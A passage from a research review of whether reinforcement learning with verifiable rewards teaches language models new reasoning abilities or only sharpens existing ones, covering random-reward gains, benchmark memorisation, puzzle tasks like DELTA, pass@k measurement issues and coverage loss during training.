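Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. As described earlier, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by almost three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. A random reward can't teach mathematics, so this improvement must come from something the model could already do.

The effect of random rewards is harder to explain, because they are independent of the response, so positive and negative advantages should cancel out on average. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations. One is that clipping upsets this balance and strengthens behaviours the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that training makes the model more likely to produce test answers it has memorised. The third is that strong models improve under random rewards for reasons beyond clipping or memorisation, since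 gains also appear outside the Qwen family.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the gains from random rewards reflect memorised answers. They reproduced these gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or no benefit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base Qwen model did much worse when its input followed the official chat template, so part of the apparent gain came from adjusting to that format during training.

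Their study also included the test in which the Qwen model, given only 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, completed the text of over half of them and correctly answered 53.6%. It completed just 0.4% of the Minerva problems and none from a version of LiveMathBench released after the model.

To rule out memorisation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. Only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged its arithmetic.

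Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by studying Qwen2.5's internal workings, and argues that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises clipping, which under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, and used training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Apparently, an instruction can prompt useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

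The results with spurious rewards therefore show that a model's benchmark score can rise without new learning, particularly for Qwen models on older tests. Correct rewards may still do more than spurious ones. In the arithmetic experiment, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance above what Wu, Zhang and colleagues regard as the base model's ceiling. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they estimate such a ceiling from only 16 attempts per problem.

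## What is the evidence that this training can teach new abilities?

Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from benchmarks that base models can largely solve given enough attempts. In Yue and colleagues' tests, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved all but seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, so training could have shown expansion only on those seven. The best evidence for expansion comes from tasks that the base model always fails, most of which researchers created to test for expansion.

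### A puzzle language the model had never seen

The clearest evidence comes from DELTA, a set of programming tasks that *RL Grokking Recipe* introduced in September 2025. One group of tasks adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours, written as a string such as RBRR. A solution is a factory made of connected nodes. A puller node removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to it, and a painter node adds a colour at the back. The factory accepts a robot by sending it to the end node. A robot that goes nowhere or loops forever counts as rejected.

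The models could not have memorised solutions to these puzzles, because the researchers invented both the puzzles and the text syntax, and solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites. The underlying theory is less new, since such a factory is close to a finite-state machine, a standard topic in computer science.

The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given pattern, such as BRRR. The researchers used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 0% on pass@128. If that means it failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was at most about 0.02%, at 95% confidence. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO in three ways.

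| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | No learning, because every rollout failed |
| Share of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed as a warm-up, then pass or fail | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to about 100% |

The warm-up only had to raise the success rate slightly. Each step sampled 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total, so a success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one correct program in about half the steps. The model still wrote about 346,000 programs before the jump. The researchers call the jump "grokking", a term for abrupt success after long stagnation, but a low starting success rate is enough to produce such a curve. Nemotron-14B showed the same pattern on HAS, as did the Qwen model on a related family of puzzles.

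The paper shows one response to the BRRR puzzle from before training and one from after. The earlier response already described a finite-state machine to track how much of the pattern had appeared. But its program rejected the robot at the first colour out of place, so it would have rejected RBRRR, which contains the pattern. After training, the program instead returned to the correct earlier state and kept scanning. By the pass@128 measure this is expansion, since a model that always failed now nearly always succeeds. In this example, though, training seems to have taught the model to implement a plan it could already produce.

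### Where the skill carried over

The trained model solved HAS puzzles with patterns it had not seen, but the recipe failed on the PREPEND family, where the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape. The full-pass rate on PREPEND stayed at zero even with partial credit. Painters add colours only at the back, so a solution has to add the new colours and then move the whole original tape behind them.

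The researchers tested wider transfer on another DELTA task, BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program to predict where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on basic versions of six skills, such as handling a rotating container or gravity, with 1,000 problems for each.

| Test after training | Programs fully correct |
|---|---|
| New basic problems | 70–85% |
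| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Two skills combined | 60–70% |
| Special paths that repeat exactly | Near zero |

The most impressive result is on the combined problems, almost none of which the model solved before training. Training brought almost no progress on the repeating paths, which require a different insight into the motion. The base model could already solve some of the basic problems, so this experiment does not show how far a skill would transfer if the model had initially failed at it completely.

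### Can a pass-or-fail reward do this alone?

The HAS result shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model a skill it lacked. But the training used partial credit, which gives more information than a sparse reward, so the result doesn't show that a single bit per response is enough.

Training on easier puzzles first could replace the partial credit. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on basic puzzles and then on puzzles about matching regular expressions. When number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty replaced the regular-expression puzzles, its pass rate on HAS stayed low.

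In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used only a pass-or-fail reward. They pre-trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything in its training data. In this language, rules expand a letter into a longer string, for example b into dff, and a contraction reverses a rule. The model receives a long string and must contract it, step by step, to the letter it came from. The reward is 1 if the steps follow the required format and the last letter is right, even if some steps break the rules.

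Responses could have at most 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary step-by-step solution to harder problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The model did this by learning shortcuts that combine contractions into one step. For example, if ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, the model can go directly from bae to a. The pre-training data contained no such steps. Valid shortcuts started to become more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary contractions by about 12,500. The model also reused shortcuts it had found earlier, so its success did not depend on finding one by chance each time.

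The comparison with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct responses, helps explain why. With imitation, scores rose faster at first but then levelled off, and many of the shortcuts the model produced were invalid. Imitation copies everything in a successful response, including steps that broke the rules. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it suppresses steps more common in failures.

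The result answers the objection about partial credit, with two reservations. First, 60% of the training problems came from the easiest level, and the base model solved half of the held-out problems at that level within 64 attempts, so the early successes came from easier problems. Second, the token limit created much of the difficulty. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of the hard problems by a longer method, in which case training taught it a shorter way to do something it could already partly do. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. The model's shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on one type of simplification that training had never required.

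### A few worked examples at the edge of ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities on ordinary mathematics problems. The method repeats three steps.

1. The current model attempts each of about 1,950 training problems up to 256 times, and the trainer sorts the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer took.
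2. Another model, the teacher, writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the edge of the current model's ability. Some of these took it more than 32 attempts, and others remained unsolved after 256. The trainer fine-tunes the model on these solutions.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but usually also enough solvable ones to give a signal.

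Over three rounds, each model saw between 60 and 103 worked solutions. The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Model | Base | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

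On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied by model, with a gain of 14 points for Qwen3-8B and a loss of 15 for Llama. Across the five models, the base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. The curriculum models solved 226 of these and failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded, a difference too large to be chance.

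It is much less clear that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. Cai and colleagues did not test models fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions without the GRPO stage, and distillation alone can raise coverage. The model practised on only a hundred examples, but they targeted exactly what it was failing at.

The base scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B solved 40% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts, compared with 77% in tests by Yue and colleagues, who may have allowed more attempts. The DeepSeek model, which its developer had already trained to reason at length, solved only 17%. The paper does not state its limit on response length, and a tight one could produce such scores by cutting off responses before the answer. If that happened, the curriculum may have raised coverage partly by teaching the models to finish in time. The paper's pass@1 figures are unreliable too. One table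 lists 63.9% as the pass@1 score of the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, but another lists 63.9% as pass@2 and 46.1% as pass@1.

### When better steps add up to a new ability

Sharpening and expansion need not be opposites. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making individual steps more reliable can bring a whole problem within reach. They use the same product rule as Huang and colleagues' theory of implicit curricula. If a solution needs M independent steps, each with success rate s, the success rate on the whole problem is

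p = s^M

| Steps | s = 0.5 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.36 |

If a problem has ten steps, raising s, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.5 to 0.95 lifts the success rate on the whole problem from about 0.001 to 0.60. With twenty steps, a model with s = 0.5 would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution, while a model with s = 0.95 succeeds on more than a third of its attempts.

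A model can learn from the individual steps of a long problem if the trainer sets them as separate problems. When the model's success rate on a step is 0.5, a group of its sampled answers almost always includes both correct and incorrect ones, which provides a learning signal. The model can therefore improve on long problems without ever being rewarded for solving one.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four invented symbol systems. In one, k and p stand for two knitting stitches and K and P undo them, so kp followed by PK cancels out. The second uses turns of a Rubik's cube, the third uses coded integers, and the fourth uses the positions of three lettered wheels. They used GRPO to train models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations.

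The researchers selected the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, 22.6% of these problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate within that group was about 60%. To check the explanation, the researchers also tested each step separately and multiplied the success rates. The product correlated with success on the whole problem (coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96). Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

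For an individual step, this is sharpening, since the model could already do it some of the time. For the whole problem, it counts as expansion when measured with 128 attempts, but that is a small number. In the paper's example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It would fail 128 attempts in a row almost three times in four, but about 1,200 attempts would give it a 95% chance of at least one success. So the model could probably already solve some of the problems counted as new abilities, but only rarely.

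The result is compatible with the support argument but makes it matter less in practice, because nobody can sample a model millions of times on every problem.

### Does practice on the parts teach the whole?

The product formula assumes that the model already knows how to combine the steps. In Wang and colleagues' problems, the expression shows which operations to perform. Other experiments have mostly found that the model must practise combining skills.

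In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required working out the functions' output. When these problems used only one function at a time, the model became good at single functions but could not combine them. When the problems applied one function to the result of another, it learned to handle new pairs and chains of more than two functions. The ability carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

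He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry with data structures such as arrays and search trees. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations, with pass-or-fail rewards and the same number of training steps in both cases. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and largely maintained or improved it on single operations.

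Longer problems explain part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' result. Wang and colleagues tested problems of up to five operations, whereas He and colleagues tested up to 30. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 77% of five-step sequences but only 21% of thirty-step ones. He and colleagues add that the intermediate states in a long sequence may differ from the inputs on which the model practised single operations.

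It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning can get a model to start combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills and trained directly on the longer problems. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding. The results may differ because these problems were too long for the model to solve even once, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model could start with pairs.

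*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills only if they had already learned each one separately. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters that had first learned the separate skills reached 36.9% on the paper's zero-shot test after reinforcement learning, against 10.5% for one fine-tuned directly on combined problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also found the separate skills necessary but not sufficient, because models also had to see the skills combined before they could use them in new combinations.

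These findings weaken the idea that getting better at individual steps is enough for a model to produce long solutions, but they strengthen the case that training can teach new abilities. If practice on single skills does not teach a model to combine them, and reinforcement learning on simple combinations does, then that training has taught the model more than how to use each skill reliably.

### From puzzles to mathematics

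Invented tasks can rule out memorised answers, but they may not represent mathematics. The prompt states their few rules, whereas much of the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in finding which steps to take. *OMEGA* (2025) tested transfer on generated mathematics problems and found much less of it. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed problems that required both. Accuracy on problems that needed a new kind of strategy stayed near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that skills are easier to combine in programming tasks like BouncingSim because a program can join two existing modules, while a mathematical solution may need a new idea to connect two skills.

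AI systems solved a series of long-open mathematical problems in 2026, so trained models can clearly reach results that nobody had before. How much reinforcement learning contributed is unclear, because no developer appears to have published how the base model does on such problems with many attempts. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They trained gpt-oss-120b, already a reasoning model, on one open problem at a time. One, from Erdős, was about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between their members occurs too often. Training lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but the model without this training also beat the old record, reaching 0.380906 with the same 25,600 attempts. On a second problem, about an inequality, only the trained model set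 a record. Some of its lead may come from better search, because it could build on its earlier solutions while the untrained model started afresh each time. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) found that adding reinforcement learning to search consistently beat search alone on four open problems. Both methods gave higher rewards for better bounds, so their results are only weak evidence of what a pass-or-fail reward could achieve on such problems.

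## Why do the studies disagree?

The studies of sharpening and expansion rarely use the same experiment. They differ in what counts as solving a problem, how familiar the problems are to the base model, how long training lasts and how they define "new". Some of these differences are large enough to reverse a result.

### Does the reasoning have to be correct?

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which credits a response only if both the final answer and the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, are correct.

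An 8-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each response three times. The researchers reported separate scores requiring at least one approval, a majority, or all three. They also read some of the rejected solutions themselves. In one, the base model treated a rhombus as a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, yet reached the correct answer, 480.

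Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model trained from it using *DAPO*'s recipe. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k. When they also checked the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model also found sound solutions given enough attempts, and training brought no gain on Minerva. The evidence for gains at every k therefore comes from two contests with 30 problems each.

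The paper also explains why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose a share c of responses reason soundly, and that sound reasoning gives a correct answer with probability u and flawed reasoning with a lower probability v. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(u − v) / σ

flawed reasoning: −c(u − v) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 0.2, u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. But a flawed response that reaches the right answer still earns the full reward. In the researchers' own training run, the judge rejected the reasoning in about 30% of correct responses to a typical question that the model had learned to answer almost every time. Groups for such questions are nearly all correct, so training could no longer remove the flaws.

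The weak point is the judge that Wen and colleagues used. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested it on 720 correct solutions by two newer models, both intact and damaged in controlled ways. The judge accepted 90% of the intact solutions, 92% of those with a number changed in the middle, and 71% of those with a wrong final answer. Two larger judges rejected most wrong answers but also missed the changed numbers.

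This weakens the AIME result but doesn't overturn it. A judge might notice when a solution mistakes a rhombus for a square but miss a single altered number in a long solution. In the same audit, another judge approved 62% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer ones, so something in the older models' reasoning does affect judges' verdicts. But a judge that misses subtle errors may overrate the model that writes more fluently, which could well be the trained one. The check has little effect on newer models: it lowered pass@64 by an average of 4.1 points for models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, compared with 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models.

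Hand checks of the reasoning do not settle the matter. Yue and colleagues found mostly sound reasoning in the base model's rare successes, and both groups checked solutions to only a few problems.

Programming provides better evidence, since a model can rarely guess a program that passes a good set of tests. The conference version of the paper by Wen and colleagues (2026) added a programming comparison, in which AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B stayed ahead of the distilled model they were both trained from on LiveCodeBench at up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in programming with other models, so guessing cannot fully explain the disagreement. In mathematics, a Skywork model had no clear lead over its starting model at large k, even when the judge checked the reasoning.

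### Attempts, temperature and response length

The choice of k can decide the outcome for a single trained model. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 7,500 MATH problems and published these pass@k scores:

| Benchmark | Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | 13.6 | 43.5 | 66.7 |
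| | GRPO | 22.6 | 51.9 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 6.4 | 23.6 | 46.7 |
| | GRPO | 9.2 | 26.4 | 46.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Base | 28.1 | 78.1 | 100.0 |
| | GRPO | 40.1 | 76.9 | 90.6 |

At k = 256, the trained model leads by two problems on AIME 2024, ties on another benchmark and trails on the third. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so random guessing would solve nearly every question within 256 attempts. The base model's perfect score there is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons.

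*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, which counts the problems a model solves in at least a share τ of its attempts. In the earlier example, training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.30 to 0.90 and lowers it on the other from 0.02 to 0. The base model covers one problem at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8, while the trained model covers one at both. But the base model scores higher on pass@k with 256 attempts.

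Temperature matters because it changes the probabilities of rare steps. Suppose a correct solution must begin with a token that has a probability of 1%, one wrong token has the other 99%, and the rest of the solution always succeeds after the correct token. At a temperature of 1, pass@256 is 92%. At 0.6, the correct token's probability drops to 0.05% and pass@256 to 11%. If the software also samples only from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, as Yue and colleagues' did, the model never writes the correct token and fails at every k. A problem that stays unsolved under such settings may still have solutions in the model's full distribution. But raising the temperature also adds mistakes elsewhere in the response.

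The limit on response length can matter as much. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with the distilled model it was trained from, on the same 1,000 problems with up to 64 attempts.

| Token limit | Starting model's responses cut off | Trained model's responses cut off | Does the starting model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
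| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but without statistical support |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

Because cut-off responses count as wrong, a tight limit on response length lowers the score of the model that writes longer responses. Here the limit hid the starting model's advantage at large k.

Many published crossings may also be due to chance. Yang counted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine released models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. One barely met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

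Later tests also found some crossings. Yang tested four models on 1,060 competition problems with a 32,000-token limit and 128 attempts per problem. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their starting model between about 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models, one of them AceReason-Nemotron, showed no clear loss. Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and gave each model 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of it throughout. For small models on mathematics, these results are stronger evidence of lost coverage than the original curves.

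The loss is concentrated in a few problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Across the models Yang studied, the trained model never solved about 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, and these account for the whole deficit at large k. On these problems, the trained model almost always finished its response but kept giving the same wrong answer. It usually failed even when given an opening of up to 4,096 tokens from a correct solution. Other problems that the starting model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts became two to seven times easier, and an average over all the problems hides both changes.

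### How familiar are the problems?

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) attributes the conflicting results to differences in how well the base model can already do the task. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first.

The paper's controlled experiment uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained a network to recognise digits on a set where the frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to i^(−1.2), so the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained it with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for naming the right digit, on sets made up mostly of common digits, mostly of rare ones, or of all digits equally.

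Training on the common digits or on all digits equally reduced coverage. Training on the rare digits raised coverage at first, but coverage later fell as the network forgot the common ones. When the network started from random parameters, coverage did not fall. The more uneven the first training set, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

Language models showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on all MATH problems, only the hard ones, or only the easy ones, leaving out problems that remained unsolved after training. The table gives pass@128.

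| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Training on hard problems raises scores by about a point at most, so the result mainly shows that it avoids the losses that easy problems cause. Overall pass@128 fell when training on hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, but it kept rising on problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model would solve some of those problems by chance in any new set of attempts, but chance would not produce a steady rise during training. One run can therefore expand coverage on some problems and reduce it on others, and the test set determines which effect is larger.

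*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. Zhou also raised pass@256, by excluding the easier problems from the updates and holding the policy close to the base model on them. Both results fit Zhou's explanation of lost coverage, since both methods limit the damage done by training on easier problems.

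The primacy-bias paper also measured how far training moves a model. It predicted each trained model's outputs by assuming that they change linearly as the parameters move away from the base model. The KL divergence between the predicted and actual outputs was at most 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two fine-tuned models. The models trained by reinforcement learning thus stayed much closer to the base model, although the models also differed in their training data. Small changes can still matter, because shifting a few decisive tokens can make a failed attempt succeed.

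### Does coverage come back with longer training?

Yao and colleagues propose that both sides are right about different stages of training. Early on, the policy mostly samples a common correct solution and some incorrect ones. Training makes the correct one more likely, so coverage shrinks. Once that solution's probability approaches 1, it rises more slowly. If the policy then samples a rare but better solution, training can shift probability to it and expand coverage.

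The argument rests on how much an update changes a token's logit, the number from which the model computes the token's probability. On average,

change in logit of v = η × π(v) × A(v)

where η is the learning rate, π(v) the token's probability and A(v) its advantage. A rare token barely moves at first because π(v) is small. Yao and colleagues illustrate the two stages with three options, of which a rare one earns a higher reward than a common one and the third earns nothing.

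With a 0-or-1 reward, however, two correct solutions to the same problem receive the same reward. Both then have an advantage of 1 − p, where p is their combined probability. The more common solution gains probability faster because its current probability, π(v), is larger. Both stop gaining as p approaches 1, so the rarer solution remains less likely. Yao and colleagues reply that the probability ratios used in the update give some correct responses more weight, but nothing makes those ratios favour the better solution.

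The account is more plausible for habits that a model uses on many problems. If a quick method works 60% of the time and a careful one 90%, the careful method has the higher average reward and can eventually replace the quick one.

So far, longer training on mathematics has mostly lowered coverage. It fell between steps 150 and 450 in Yue and colleagues' run and by step 2,048 in the primacy-bias study. Yang confirmed a crossing in two small models, including ProRL, whose developers trained it for unusually long to expand its abilities. Coverage did grow late in training on the DELTA puzzles and the artificial language described earlier, but the models had almost no coverage to lose on those hard problems, so the results cannot show a recovery.

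Yao and colleagues' experiments do not test the later stage either. They trained one version only on responses with negative advantages, which moves probability away from failures without concentrating it on particular successes. On AIME 2025, this version's pass@256 was 66.7%, against 46.7% for both ordinary GRPO and the base model, a difference of six problems. This suggests a way to avoid the early loss, although on AIME 2024 the version was no better than GRPO.

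Researchers could test the two-stage account directly by training one model for thousands of steps without changing the data or the settings. The data would have to stay fixed because new problems could themselves cause a recovery in coverage. At regular intervals, the researchers would give the model the same large number of attempts at unseen problems, sorted by how often the base model solved them. If the account is right, coverage should fall and then rise above its starting level.

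### Does the strategy survive harder problems?

A model can also learn a good method and then fail to use it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (November 2026), Pang and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model had to find several inputs that produce a given output. It could do this by derivation, working backwards through the function, or by enumeration, guessing whole strings and testing them. Enumeration soon becomes impractical as the strings get longer, since there are 10,000 strings of four digits and 10 billion of ten.

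The training set had 50,000 tasks built from 18 functions. Each task had two inputs to find and an output of four to six digits. On six unseen functions, the trained model was right about 90% of the time and used derivation in 85% of its responses. Pang and Wang then made the tasks harder by asking for more inputs, lengthening the outputs, doing both, or using functions that change the length of the string.

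When the model had to find more inputs, accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three kinds of task, the share of responses that used derivation fell below half, and on the functions that change the length, accuracy fell to 6%. Most failures were long enumerations that reached the token limit. The model could still use derivation, the better method, but often did not choose it. A simple classifier could partly predict this choice from the model's internal activations before the model wrote any reasoning.

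Adding an equal number of tasks with exactly one correct input nearly doubled the use of derivation on the changed tasks and raised accuracy on them, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Raising their share to three-quarters increased derivation further but lowered accuracy, because the model had less practice finding several answers. Two models can therefore perform equally well on problems like those in training but very differently on others. Researchers who test only one kind of problem may conclude that training taught a general skill or that it taught nothing, depending on which kind they chose.

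### Three meanings of "new"

If "new" means absent from the base model's distribution, almost nothing a model writes after RLVR is new, because the base model gives every text some probability. The claim that RLVR only sharpens that distribution is then true, but it would be true of any training method. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They therefore base their argument on realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

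If a "new" ability means solving problems that the model could not solve before training within a stated number of attempts, both sides have evidence. Training made previously unsolved problems solvable in DELTA, in the artificial language and in parts of the mathematics tests. In mathematics, models also stopped solving some problems they could solve before, often more than they gained. The studies allow different numbers of attempts, so an ability that counts as new in one study may not count as new in another.

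If "new" means usable on problems outside the training set, the case for RLVR is stronger. Pass@1 rises on unseen problems in most of these studies, including Yue and colleagues', although sharpening alone can cause this. DELTA's trained model went further and solved unseen puzzles of a kind that the base model always failed. *OMEGA* and the changed tasks in Pang and Wang's study show that transfer to quite different problems remains rare.

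### The main studies compared

| Study | Task | Training data | Reward | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mathematics, code, images | Mostly other groups' released models; own runs on 2,000 problems | Pass or fail | Pass@k, up to 1,024 | Base model overtakes |
| *The Invisible Leash* | Mathematics, science, code | Released models | Mostly pass or fail | Problems solved in up to 8,192 attempts | More lost than gained |
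| Wen and colleagues | Mathematics, code | Released models | Pass or fail | CoT-Pass@K and pass@k, up to 1,024 | Lasting gains on AIME and in code |
| Yang | Competition mathematics | Released models; own GRPO runs | Pass or fail | Paired pass@k, up to 4,096 | Small models lose coverage; two 7B models show no clear loss |
| *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* | Digit images, mathematics | MNIST; MATH sorted by difficulty | Pass or fail | Pass@128 | Hard problems help; easy ones reduce coverage |
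| Yao and colleagues | Mathematics, general knowledge | 7,500 MATH problems | Pass or fail | Pass@k, up to 256 | Depends on the benchmark |
| Pang and Wang | Reversing string functions | 50,000 generated tasks | Share of required answers found | Accuracy on changed tasks | Good strategy often abandoned |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* (DELTA) | Puzzle programs | 742 puzzles | Share of tests passed, then pass or fail | Pass@128 before training, accuracy after | From 0% to about 100% |
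| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Artificial language | Generated problems, most of them easy | Pass or fail | Up to 1,024 attempts | Unsolved problems become solvable |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics | About 1,950 problems and up to 103 worked solutions | Pass or fail | Pass@256 | Coverage rises, perhaps because of the worked solutions |
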